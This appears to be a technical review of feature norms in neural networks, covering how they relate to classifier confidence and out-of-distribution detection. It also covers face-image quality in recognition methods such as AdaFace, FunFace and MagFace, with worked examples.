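# Feature norms in neural networks as a sign of input quality, familiarity and confidence

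## Feature vectors, their length, and how length becomes confidence

In a neural network classifier, the feature norm is the length of the feature vector, the list of numbers the network computes for an input just before it scores the possible classes. Images like those in the training data tend to produce longer vectors than images of something new, and in face recognition the length tends to rise with photo quality. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, collect earlier reports of such patterns in photographs of everyday objects, in faces, and in person search, where the norm separates people from the background.

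The pattern matters because a classifier returns an answer for every image it receives, including images of things that are not on its list of classes. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a medical system, which may label a disease absent from its training data as one of the diseases it was trained on. The norm takes almost no computation and requires no retraining, so if it tracked unfamiliarity well, it would be an easy way to flag such images. Whether it does depends on what makes the feature vector long, starting with the arithmetic of the last layer.

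### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned offsets (biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) divides the network into a feature extractor, which is everything up to the last layer, and a linear classifier that acts on the extractor's output. That output is the feature vector, written f below. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the extractor ends with 2,048 small grids of numbers, and averaging each grid gives a feature vector with 2,048 entries.

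The feature norm ‖f‖ is usually the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Some authors use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. For the vector (3, 4), the L2 norm is 5 and the L1 norm is 7.

The last layer holds one weight vector wₖ for each class k. Multiplying wₖ and f entry by entry and adding up the products gives the class's raw score, or logit. Leaving the bias aside, this sum has a geometric form:

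zₖ = ‖f‖ · ‖wₖ‖ · cos θₖ

Here θₖ is the angle between the feature vector and the weight vector of class k. The weight norms ‖wₖ‖ are fixed once training ends. What varies with the image is the set of angles, which differ by class, and the feature norm, which is the same for every class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the largest logit gets the largest probability, and that probability is the classifier's confidence.

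Suppose a classifier has three classes, A, B and C, with weight vectors of length one and no biases. An image's feature vector has cosines of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 with these weight vectors. Lengthening the feature vector without changing its direction gives the following results.

| Feature norm | Logits (A, B, C) | Probabilities (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.67, 0.20, 0.13 |
| 5 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 |
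| 10 | 8, 2, 0 | 0.997, 0.002, 0.0003 |

The vector has the same direction and the chosen class is A in every row, but the confidence rises from two thirds to near certainty.

Statisticians call this operation changing the temperature. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, define the inverse temperature as a positive number β that multiplies all the logits. As β increases from near zero, the probabilities shift from nearly equal to concentrated on the top class, and their entropy (a measure of how spread out they are) falls. To correct an overconfident classifier, engineers fit a single β on held-out labelled data and use it for all images. The feature norm has the same place in the formula as β, but its value differs from image to image.

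If the classifier has biases, lengthening the feature vector can change the chosen class, because the biases do not grow with the vector. If class B in the example had a bias of 1, it would win at norm 1 (1.2 against 0.8) and lose at norm 2 (1.4 against 1.6). The norm can also grow without changing the logits, because, as *CORE* (2026) points out, they depend only on the part of the feature vector that lies along the class weights. If the vector of norm 5 gains a component of length 12 at right angles to all three weight vectors, its norm rises to 13, but its cosines shrink by the same factor and the logits remain 4, 1 and 0. So a longer vector means higher confidence only if the angles stay the same, and the norm can carry information that the confidence does not.

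### Why training lengthens the vectors

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If A is correct in the example, the loss is 0.41 at norm 2, 0.07 at norm 5 and 0.003 at norm 10. The image is on the right side of the boundary at all three norms, and the loss falls only because the vector gets longer. If B is correct, the loss for the same mistake rises from 1.61 to 3.07 to 6.00 as the vector gets longer.

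The slope of the loss with respect to the norm explains both cases. With weight vectors of length one, this slope equals the average of the cosines, weighted by the current probabilities, minus the cosine of the correct class. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the slope is negative whenever the correct class has the largest cosine, and gradient descent lengthens the vector. The slope gets closer to zero as the norm grows. For class A, it is about −0.23 at norm 2, −0.04 at norm 5 and −0.002 at norm 10.

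Mattei and Loureiro prove the corresponding result for one factor β applied to a whole labelled set. A best finite β exists if the classifier makes at least one error on the set; otherwise, the loss keeps falling as β grows. Large networks often classify their training images almost perfectly, so they are at or near the case where no finite β is best.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, make the same argument about the length of the logit vector. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and measured the average logit norm throughout training. The norm rose both for CIFAR-10 images and for images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that the network never trained on. In one pair of images they show, the network gave both the CIFAR-10 image and the house number a confidence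 of 1.0.

Some of the growth can happen in the class weights instead of the features, because the norms affect the logit only through their product ‖f‖ · ‖wₖ‖. Yu and colleagues note that cross-entropy pushes up both norms. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) reports that the class weights' norms grew much larger under cross-entropy than under an alternative loss, and that average confidence under cross-entropy was close to 1. The other way to lower the loss is to turn the feature vector towards the correct class's weights. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (2021) describes training as increasing the norms and shrinking the angles towards zero at the same time.

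In practice, the main limit on feature length is weight decay, a penalty on the size of the network's parameters. Zhu and colleagues add it to the loss as (λ/2)‖Θ‖², where Θ stands for all the parameters and λ sets the strength. It affects the feature vector indirectly, because smaller parameters generally produce shorter vectors. In a simplified version, with a penalty of (λ/2)‖f‖² on the vector itself, a λ of about 0.008 would stop the growth at norm 5 in the three-class example with A correct. The loss lengthens the vector less strongly as the norm grows, and at norm 5 the penalty would exactly offset it. Without any such penalty, the loss has no minimum at a finite length, and Zhu and colleagues note that earlier theoretical studies put limits on the features for this reason.

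Park and colleagues argue that the stretching of vectors during training is not a general explanation for why familiar images have long ones. In a network they trained with weight decay, the overall feature norm fell during training, yet familiar and unfamiliar images stayed clearly separated. They instead identify the norm with the confidence of a classifier hidden inside the network. The stretching explanation also fits poorly with the house-number results, since cross-entropy lengthened the vectors of those images even though they were not used in training. The loss favors longer vectors for training images than they started with, but it contains no term for unfamiliar images. The length of their vectors is therefore a side effect of whatever the network learned, and it can be very large far from the training data.

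### Four things a long vector might mean

Researchers have treated the norm as a sign of four properties, which often occur together and are easy to confuse. Image quality is how clear the picture looks, including its sharpness, resolution, lighting and freedom from noise. Face utility is how useful a face image is for recognising the person. Familiarity is how closely the input resembles the training data. The fourth is the probability that the classifier's answer is right.

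A classifier that has a class for zebras but none for okapis may be given a sharp, well-lit photograph of an okapi. The image quality is excellent, but the familiarity is low, and the probability of a correct answer is zero because no available class is correct. The confidence may still be high if the okapi's striped legs turn the feature vector towards the zebra weights. A blurred snapshot of a zebra has poor image quality, but it belongs to a familiar class and has a fair chance of being classified correctly. Face utility also differs from image quality, since a studio portrait in full profile, with sunglasses, can be technically flawless but nearly useless for matching against a passport.

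Familiar images can also be hard to classify. *ShiftGuard* (2026) examines a ten-class image classifier whose errors cluster among the animals, with 67 dogs labelled as cats and 66 cats labelled as dogs, even though such pictures are familiar to the network. On a sample of 1,000 images, its average confidence was 0.981 and its accuracy was 92.4%, so its confidence also overstated its chance of being right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made such overconfidence widely known and recommended correcting it by fitting a single temperature. The problem has since become less uniform across models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that in some newer model families, the match between confidence and accuracy worsens only slowly as images become less like the training data.

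In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the general objection that such methods confuse being unsure of the label with facing something new. A classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs may label an airplane with confidence if the airplane shares a feature that separates the two animals, because training gave the network no reason to learn what else distinguishes airplanes. They tested for both kinds of mistake on networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Familiar images that show several labelled objects produced high uncertainty, as expected, and uncertainty scores could barely distinguish them from images of unknown classes. Images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, produced the same confidence as familiar photographs.

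They conclude that no adjustment of the score will fix this, which seems right for the cases they show. If two images produce the same feature vector, no function of that vector, including its norm, can separate them. Some errors are therefore unavoidable, but how many has to be measured.

### Baseline scores, and how to grade them

Inputs like those the network was trained on are in-distribution, and other inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD). An OOD detector gives each input a score, where higher means more familiar, and compares the score with a threshold. The feature norm can serve as this score. The usual alternatives are computed from the logits.

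The oldest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it for two separate tasks, detecting the classifier's errors and detecting OOD inputs. They knew that the raw value was misleading, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. But most real digits received higher confidence than the noise did, so the score was still useful for ranking inputs.

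The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), is log Σₖ exp(zₖ), with the sign chosen so that higher means more familiar. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the logits affects the energy score but not the confidence. In the three-class example, doubling the norm from 10 to 20 moves the confidence from 0.997 to 0.99999, while the energy score doubles from 8 to 16. In a real example from the paper, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The score remains in use, and *TriScore* (2026) includes it as one of three components after subtracting each class's average logit, since some classes have high logits regardless of the image.

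AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a detector separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

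Suppose 20 familiar images score 3, 6, and eighteen values between 9 and 11, and five unfamiliar images score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 12. The familiar image scores higher in 20 of the pairs that include the unfamiliar 2, 19 with the 4, 19 with the 5, 18 with the 7 and none with the 12. That is 76 of the 100 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 76%. Accepting 19 of the 20 familiar images requires a threshold of 6, which also accepts the unfamiliar images at 7 and 12, so the FPR95 is 40%. If the familiar 6 were 4.5 instead, the AUROC would fall only to 75%, but the threshold would have to drop to 4.5. The unfamiliar 5 would then be accepted too, raising the FPR95 to 60%.

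FPR95 thus depends on the few lowest-scoring familiar images, while AUROC averages over all the images, so a method can be better on one measure and worse on the other. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, Liu and colleagues' energy score had a better FPR95 than the softmax baseline (35.6% against 48.5%) but a slightly worse AUROC (91.0% against 91.9%).

Results also depend heavily on which unfamiliar images the testers choose. Near-OOD images, such as those of a new animal species, resemble the training data, while far-OOD images, such as textures or handwritten digits, do not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports the AUROCs below, in percent, for both baselines on a common benchmark. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.

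| Training data | Softmax, near | Softmax, far | Energy, near | Energy, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 90.7 | 87.6 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 82.5 | 90.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 | 85.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |

These results are much better than chance, which tempers Li and colleagues' verdict, but they are far from dependable. Li and colleagues report an average FPR95 above 60% for logit-based scores across 14 models trained on ImageNet. Keeping the overall level of the logits helps with far-OOD images but barely helps with near-OOD ones. On CIFAR-100, far-OOD images were harder to detect than near-OOD ones, although they are supposed to be easier.

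Papers also differ in how they assign the labels "near" and "far". For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors, so near-OOD there partly means "difficult" by definition. They count iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, as far-OOD, but the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists it as near-OOD.

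### What a threshold does in deployment

A detector's operator does not know what unfamiliar inputs will arrive, so they set the threshold using only familiar images, typically at the score that 95% of them exceed. When an input scores below the threshold, the system withholds its answer or marks it as unreliable.

A detector's flags are less useful when unfamiliar inputs are rare, and neither AUROC nor FPR95 takes this into account. Suppose 10,000 images arrive in a day and 100 of them are unfamiliar. With an FPR95 of 40%, the detector misses 40 of the unfamiliar images and flags the other 60. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar images, or 495, so about one in nine of its 555 flags is correct.

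Even the 5% holds only as long as the familiar images look like those used to set the threshold. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog. When they added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes to the in-distribution images in the ImageNet-1K test, the softmax baseline's near-OOD AUROC dropped from 76.0% to 60.8%. Many of the detectors they tried also did worse because they treated a change in an image's appearance as a change in its subject.

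## Face recognition networks whose norms follow image quality without being trained to

Engineers usually train a face recognition network as a classifier, with one class for each person in the training set. The network is then used on people outside that set, so engineers drop the class scores and keep the feature vectors. The system accepts two photographs as showing the same person if the cosine of the angle between their vectors exceeds a threshold. The lengths of the vectors don't affect the cosine, but they still vary with the photograph, even in networks trained without any information about image quality.

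### Poor photographs near the origin

Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, asked what the feature vector retains about the photograph besides the person's identity. They used two networks trained to identify people on the same public collection of faces. One had 320 features and learned entirely from that collection, while the other had 512 and built on AlexNet, an early classifier of everyday photographs. They visualised the feature space for more than 24,000 images of 500 people to see where different images lay.

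The images at the centre were all of poor quality, and quality rose steadily with distance from it. The centre is the origin, where every feature is zero, so this distance is the feature norm.

Parde and colleagues judged quality from the pictures themselves, counting an image as poor if it showed the face from an extreme angle, if something covered part of the face, or if the resolution was low. Only resolution is image quality in the narrow sense. The other two criteria concern face utility, so the finding connects the norm with a mixture of quality and utility.

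### Why Ranjan and colleagues removed the norm from training

A few months later, Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa (2017), in *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification*, tested whether the norm also predicts recognition errors. They used IJB-A, a benchmark of 25,813 stills and video frames of 500 people with wide variation in pose, resolution and lighting. Each comparison is between two templates, where a template is a group of images of one person that the system combines into a single vector. They sorted the templates into three groups by norm (below 90, 90 to 150, and above 150) and measured verification accuracy for each pairing of groups. Accuracy was very poor when both templates had low norms and highest when both had high norms, with large gaps between the groups.

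The system normalises both vectors before comparing them, so their lengths don't directly affect the result. The directions of the short vectors must therefore be less reliable. However, part of the effect may come from averaging several vectors to make a template. A template can have a low norm because the vectors for a person's images point in different directions, even if each vector is long.

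Ranjan and colleagues traced the pattern to the cross-entropy loss. Face collections consist mostly of clear, frontal pictures. Once the network classifies these correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by lengthening their vectors, as the previous section's slope calculation showed, while the rare difficult faces have little influence. They saw the pattern as a symptom of flawed training, in which the network fitted easy faces too closely and lowered the loss by changing the norm, which the cosine comparison ignores.

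To fix this, they divided each feature vector by its norm during training and multiplied it by a constant α, so that every face had a vector of the same length. The loss could then fall only if the angles improved. They illustrated this with a network that classified handwritten digits using two features. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the norms reached about 150 and each digit's vectors spread over a wide angle. With the fixed length, the spread narrowed and accuracy rose from 98.88% to 99.05%.

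The constant cannot be too small, or even a perfectly placed vector receives a low probability. Ranjan and colleagues estimated the minimum by assuming that the vector points exactly at its own class and that nearly all other classes lie at right angles to it. For C classes and a target probability p, this gives:

α = log( p(C − 2) / (1 − p) )

For 13,403 people and a probability of 0.9, the formula gives a minimum fixed length α of 11.7. The experiments agreed fairly well. At a threshold that accepted one in 10,000 different-person pairs, the network accepted 55% of same-person pairs with ordinary cross-entropy, 26% with α at 8, 62% at 12 and 74% at 24. For 58,207 people the formula gives about 13, but accuracy on another benchmark improved only with α above 30. On this larger training set, the best α raised the share of same-person pairs accepted from 73% to 83%. The derivation assumes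 fewer classes than twice the number of features, or 1,024 here, and both training sets have more.

Later losses for face recognition, including the widely used CosFace and ArcFace, kept the normalisation, so the length of the vector does not affect the loss. In networks trained with these losses, the norm before normalisation still followed image quality, which suggests that the stretching of easy faces is not the whole reason for the pattern.

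### AdaFace puts the norm back as a guide

*AdaFace* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2022) measured this remaining relationship on 1,534 images from a training set, using quality scores from BRISQUE, a program that estimates visible distortion from the statistics of pixel brightness. By the end of training, the norm had a correlation of 0.52 with the quality score, and a network trained with ArcFace showed a similar trend. At that correlation, a straight line through the data accounts for only about 27% of the variation in the norm. The researchers had also cropped, blurred or recoloured some of the images, which probably widened the range of quality beyond that of the original photographs.

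Kim and colleagues used the norm to distinguish training images that nobody could identify from clear faces in unusual poses. The clear faces are worth learning from, but the network can lower its loss on an unidentifiable image only by picking up incidental cues, such as the colour of the clothing. The probability of the correct person does not separate the two kinds of image, because it can be low for both.

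The raw norm depends on the network and changes during training, so AdaFace standardises it. With μ and σ as running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the norms, the standardised norm is:

q = (‖f‖ − μ) / (σ / h), clipped to lie between −1 and 1

The constant h is 0.33, so the norm must be about three standard deviations from the mean before q reaches either limit.

The value q then sets the margin, a handicap that the loss applies to the correct class during training. A margin forces the network to place a face closer to its own class than a correct answer alone would require. CosFace subtracts a constant from the correct class's cosine, and ArcFace adds a constant to its angle. AdaFace does both, in proportions that depend on q:

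z = s · (cos(θ + a) − b), with a = −m·q and b = m·q + m

Here θ is the angle to the correct class, s is a fixed scale of 64 and m is 0.4. The logits of all other classes are s times their cosines. At q = 0 the angular margin is zero and the loss is CosFace. At q = −1 the subtracted term is zero and the loss is ArcFace with a margin of 0.4 radians, or about 23 degrees. At q = 1 the angular margin is about −23 degrees and the subtracted term is 0.8.

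Suppose the norms in training average 25 with a standard deviation of 5. An image with a norm of 41 gets (41 − 25) / 15.15 = 1.06, which AdaFace clips to 1. An image with a norm of 9 gets −1.06, which it clips to −1. The margins change how strongly each image pulls on the network. Without the constant s, the strength of the pull is (1 − p) · sin(θ + a) / sin θ, where p is the probability of the correct person. If the nearest wrong person has a cosine of 0.3 and all others are negligible, the formula gives these values.

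| Angle to the correct person | Pull at norm 41 | Pull at norm 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 40° | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| 60° | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| 80° | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 100° | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The pull grows with difficulty for the high-norm image. For the low-norm image, it peaks a little beyond 50 degrees, where the image begins to fall on the wrong side of the boundary, and weakens as the image gets harder. Training therefore emphasizes hard cases among the clear faces and borderline cases among the poor ones. The change is mostly in relative emphasis, since the low-norm image still has the stronger pull at 60 and 80 degrees, and the high-norm image overtakes it only past 90 degrees.

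AdaFace treats q as a constant when it computes the gradient, so training cannot change the norm to get an easier margin. Otherwise the network would learn to shorten its vectors, and the norm would stop reflecting quality. Lowering q raises the logit for the correct identity at every angle. For an image at 60 degrees, lowering q from 1 to −1 raises it from −0.1 to 7.9 with no change in direction. MagFace, an earlier method, lets the gradient through because its purpose is to train the norm.

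On TinyFace, a benchmark of low-resolution faces, a network trained with AdaFace ranked the right person first in 68.2% of searches, against 63.9% for the best earlier network trained on the same images. On clear photographs, it was about as accurate as competing methods. With a newer training set, its lead over ArcFace on TinyFace was smaller, at 72.0% to 71.1%.

The choice of the norm explains only part of the gain. In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues replaced the norm with other signals and averaged several measures of accuracy on surveillance video. The average was 35.4 with the norm, 35.2 with the probability of the correct person and 34.6 with BRISQUE, compared with 32.9 for an earlier loss that ignored image quality. Using the probability therefore kept nearly all of the improvement. BRISQUE was at a disadvantage because they computed it before cropping and blurring the images.

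### Image quality and face utility come apart

A correlation with BRISQUE shows that the norm partly follows visible distortion, but not how well the norm predicts whether a face can be recognised. In *A Deep Insight into Measuring Face Image Utility*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much a face image's visible quality can differ from its usefulness for recognition. They compared 25 scores, some designed for photographs in general and others for faces, using three recognition networks. For each score, they discarded the lowest-scoring images and measured how often the system failed to match two pictures of the same person (a false non-match) among the rest. They set the match threshold so that one in 1,000 pairs of different people was wrongly matched. If a score measures usefulness for recognition well, the false non-match rate drops quickly as more images are discarded.

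Discarding 40% of the images in VGGFace2, a varied collection of faces, using the best face-specific score reduced the error rate of the recognition network SphereFace to 10.8%. Using the best general score, BRISQUE, left it at 27.0%. With ArcFace, a stronger network, the corresponding rates were 5.9% and 7.2%. General image quality was therefore of some use, but how much depended on the recogniser. Fu and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture influenced the scores, and found that the background often affected the general scores, while the middle of the face had the most influence on the face-specific ones.

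*FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) applied this distinction to the norm. In its tests on XQLFW, a benchmark whose images differ greatly in quality, discarding faces in order of BRISQUE score raised AdaFace's error rate, while discarding them by CR-FIQA, a score trained to predict face utility, lowered it. BRISQUE, the quality measure that had justified AdaFace's use of the norm, was therefore a poor guide to which of these faces AdaFace could recognise.

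They then plotted the norm against three face utility scores. Norm and utility rose together among the least useful faces, but among the more useful ones the norm tended to fall as utility rose, and faces with high norms varied widely in utility. This suggests that a low norm can help identify the least useful faces, but that a system that ranked more useful faces by norm would often get the order wrong. The utility scores are predictions, and members of the same team had developed two of the three. However, all three gave the same curved pattern, so a quirk of any one score is unlikely to explain it.

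### Adding face utility to the margin

FunFace keeps AdaFace's margins but changes the number that controls them. It adds the certainty ratio, which compares a face's similarity to its own class with its similarity to the nearest other class:

certainty ratio = cos θ(own) / (cos θ(nearest other) + ε)

FunFace clips both cosines to between 0 and 1, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. A face with cosines of 0.6 and 0.3 has a ratio of about 2, and a face midway between two people has a ratio of about 1. FunFace standardises the ratio the same way as the norm to get r, and replaces AdaFace's q with λq + (1 − λ)r. In the version trained on the largest number of people, λ was 0.1, so the norm made up only a tenth of the mixture.

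This is hard to reconcile with AdaFace's reasoning. The certainty ratio depends only on angles, and it can be low both for a face too blurred to identify and for a clear face in an unusual pose. AdaFace used the norm to tell these two cases apart.

FunFace improved on the published AdaFace networks on poor-quality images. On TinyFace it ranked the right person first in 73.3% of searches, up from 72.0%. On SurvFace, a surveillance benchmark, the share of same-person pairs accepted at a false accept rate of 1% rose from 10.4% to 16.2%. Results on clear photographs were mixed, with differences of a fraction of a point. The certainty ratio made the loss about sixteen times slower to compute than AdaFace's.

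Much of the TinyFace gain came from extra alterations to FunFace's training images, including added noise, rotation and masks over part of the face. When Babnik and colleagues retrained AdaFace with the same alterations, it reached 73.0%, which is 0.3 points below FunFace, or about a dozen of the benchmark's 3,728 searches. With λ at 0.9, FunFace scored 72.3%, below the retrained AdaFace, even though the two losses are then almost identical. Such a difference between near-identical methods suggests that the 0.3-point gap could be chance. The researchers did not run the same check on the surveillance benchmark, where the improvement was larger.

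In *TransFIRA+*, Tu, Narayan and colleagues (2026) object to the certainty ratio itself. A face with cosine similarities of 0.9 to the correct person and 0.8 to the nearest other person has the same margin, 0.1, as a face with similarities of 0.3 and 0.2. The original ratio, which has an extra 1 in the denominator, scores them 0.5 and 0.25. FunFace drops the extra 1, which reverses their order and gives scores of about 1.1 and 1.5. Tu and colleagues instead train a copy of the recognition network to directly predict the similarity to the person's average vector and the margin over the nearest other person.

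They also tested existing scores against the first of these quantities. MagFace's norm had a rank correlation with it of 0.57 to 0.60 on IJB-C, a collection of celebrity photographs and videos. On BRIAR, a set of long-range surveillance footage, the correlation was only 0.05 to 0.14, while their own predictor reached 0.64 to 0.86. The comparison puts the norm at some disadvantage, because it came from MagFace's network while the similarities came from two others. The same was true on IJB-C, however, so the change of network cannot by itself explain the drop. Even a norm trained to reflect quality lost most of its value on such footage, where a system most needs to know which faces to ignore.

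### Distance from the unrecognisable faces

A rival measure uses only the direction of the feature vector. In *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2023) corrupted 1,000 of 10,000 training faces with blur, rotation, covering patches and reduced resolution, then grouped all the normalised vectors by similarity. The unrecognisable faces of different people gathered in a single cluster, more than a hundred times larger than any other, whatever had made them unrecognisable. The same happened with naturally poor images and with networks trained using several losses. The researchers had expected a degraded face to move towards the boundary between its own class and a neighbouring one.

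The recognisability score is one minus the cosine between a face's vector and the centre of this cluster. A face whose vector points straight at the centre scores 0, and one whose vector is at right angles to it scores 1. If either face in a pair scores below 0.60, the system does not attempt to match them.

Refusing to match poor faces reduced false rejections on IJB-C from 45.4% to 18.9% of same-person pairs, at a threshold that wrongly accepted one in 100,000 pairs of different people. Unrecognisable faces of different people lie close together, so the system easily mistakes them for one person. Keeping such mistakes rare requires a strict threshold, which also rejects many same-person pairs. Once the system sets the unrecognisable faces aside, the threshold can be looser. SER-FIQ, a score based on how much a face's vector changes when parts of the network are randomly switched off, reduced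 false rejections to 20.2%.

Chai, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low-Resolution Face Recognition and Quality Estimation*, found that many hard-to-recognise faces in a set of very low-resolution images lay close to the same cluster. They then trained a network to push such faces away from that cluster.

The cluster and the tendency of poor images to fall near the origin could have a common cause, although Deng and colleagues describe them as unrelated because normalised vectors all have the same length. Suppose every feature vector contains the same component of length 2, and the person's face adds a component of length 20 at right angles to it. The norm is 20.1 and the recognisability score is 0.90. If blur shrinks the face's component to 1, the norm falls to 2.2 and the score to 0.11. The vector is now short and points close to the direction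 that all such images share.

In one experiment consistent with this account, Deng and colleagues removed from each vector the part along the cluster's direction, then averaged each person's vectors. False rejections fell from 11.4% to 6.4%, almost as low as the 6.3% they obtained by giving recognisable images more weight. They did not test the norm as a competing score, so it is unclear whether the cluster provides information that the norm lacks. The norm is simpler to use because it needs no sample of unrecognisable faces. The cluster's centre must be computed for each network, although Deng and colleagues could reuse one set of unrecognisable images for all of them.

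## MagFace: training the norm to measure face quality

In the networks described so far, the norm followed face quality only loosely, as a by-product of training. *MagFace* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) added the norm to the training loss so that easily recognised faces would get long vectors and hard ones short vectors, without needing quality labels. The trained system still compares faces by the angle between their vectors, and the length of each vector serves as a quality score that takes almost no extra computation.

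### From a fixed margin to one that depends on the norm

MagFace modifies ArcFace. If a face lies at angle θ from its class centre (the weight vector of the correct person), ArcFace's margin m changes its logit for that person to:

z = s · cos(θ + m)

The scale s is 64 and the margin is 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. A face 40 degrees from its centre therefore counts as if it were 69 degrees away.

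The margin is the same for every face. Meng and colleagues object that this does not control where a person's images fall within the permitted region, so a sharp portrait can end up at the edge and a blurred one near the centre. Noisy images that stay outside the region also keep a high loss, so the network may overfit to them.

MagFace makes the margin depend on the norm, written a, and adds a second term called a regulariser. The loss for one face is:

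L = −log( exp(s · cos(θ + m(a))) / [exp(s · cos(θ + m(a))) + B] ) + λ · g(a)

B is the sum of exp(s · cos θⱼ) over all the other people, and λ sets the strength of the regulariser. The norm is assumed to lie between 10 and 110. The margin rises in a straight line across this range, and the regulariser falls along a curve:

m(a) = m₁₀ + (m₁₁₀ − m₁₀) · (a − 10) / 100

g(a) = 1/a + a/110²

Meng and colleagues tried four pairs of end points for the margin, with λ fixed at 35. The best pair set the margin to 0.40 radians at norm 10 and 0.80 at norm 110. The regulariser falls from 0.101 to 0.018 over the same range of norms.

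The two changes work against each other. A longer vector brings a larger margin, which raises the classification loss, so the margin alone would push every face towards norm 10. The regulariser alone would push every face towards norm 110. A larger margin raises the loss only slightly for an easy face, so easy faces end up with long vectors and hard faces with short ones.

### Why each face has a single best norm

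Meng and colleagues prove two properties of this loss. Each face has exactly one norm that minimises it, and this best norm rises as the face gets closer to its own class centre or further from the others. Both proofs hold the direction of the vector fixed and look at the slope of the loss as the norm changes:

slope = s · m′ · (1 − p) · sin(θ + m(a)) − λ · (1/a² − 1/110²)

Here m′ is the rate at which the margin grows (0.004 per unit of norm in the best setting), and p is the probability assigned to the correct person after the margin is applied. The first part of the slope comes from the margin, which pushes the vector to shorten, and the second comes from the regulariser, which pushes it to lengthen.

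As the norm grows, the margin grows too, which raises the sine and lowers p, so the pressure to shorten increases. The pressure to lengthen weakens and reaches zero at norm 110, so the slope is positive there. At norm 10 the slope is negative if λ is large enough. Because the slope rises steadily between these two norms, it crosses zero exactly once, and the loss is lowest there.

The second property follows from comparing two faces with the same norm. The one closer to its class centre has a smaller sine and a larger p, so the pressure to shorten it is weaker. This is true at every norm, so the slope of its loss crosses zero at a larger norm, which is its best norm. Moving the other people's class centres further away also raises p, and therefore the best norm.

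The proofs require the margin to increase along a straight line or an upward-bending curve, and the regulariser to bend upwards everywhere and be flat at norm 110. The strength λ must also be at least s times the steepest slope of the margin, divided by the steepness of the regulariser at norm 10. For margins from 0.40 to 0.80 this minimum is about 26, so the chosen value of 35 is enough. For the two widest ranges that Meng and colleagues tried, 0.35 to 1.00 and 0.25 to 1.60, the minimums are about 42 and 87, so the guarantee did not cover those runs. In them, the best norm of a very hard face could have fallen below 10.

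The angle plus the margin must also stay below 90 degrees, because the sine falls beyond that point. Meng and colleagues argue that this nearly always holds for a face whose correct class ranks near the top among many classes, but they assume that the angles to the classes are spread evenly between 0 and 180 degrees. In MagFace's 512-dimensional feature space, the angle between two random directions is almost always within a few degrees of 90. The argument is therefore weak for hard faces, although its conclusion can still hold, as the following example shows.

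### An easy face and a hard face

Suppose MagFace uses its best setting, the nearest wrong person has a cosine of 0.3, and all others can be ignored. An easy face lies 40 degrees from its class centre and a hard face lies 60 degrees away. Both start at norm 20, where the margin is 0.44 radians, or 25 degrees.

The easy face counts as if it were at 65 degrees. Its cosine is then 0.42, still above 0.3, and p is 0.9995. The pressure to shorten its vector is only 0.0001, while the pressure to lengthen it is 0.085. The hard face counts as if it were at 85 degrees, so its cosine is 0.08 and its p is close to zero. The pressure to shorten its vector is 0.255, three times the pressure to lengthen it. The easy face's vector should therefore grow and the hard face's should shrink, until the two pressures balance at the norms below.

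| Angle to own class centre | Best norm | Margin at that norm |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 77.5 | 38° |
| 40° | 41.5 | 30° |
| 45° | 25.0 | 26° |
| 50° | 13.4 | 24° |
| 60° | 11.7 | 23° |

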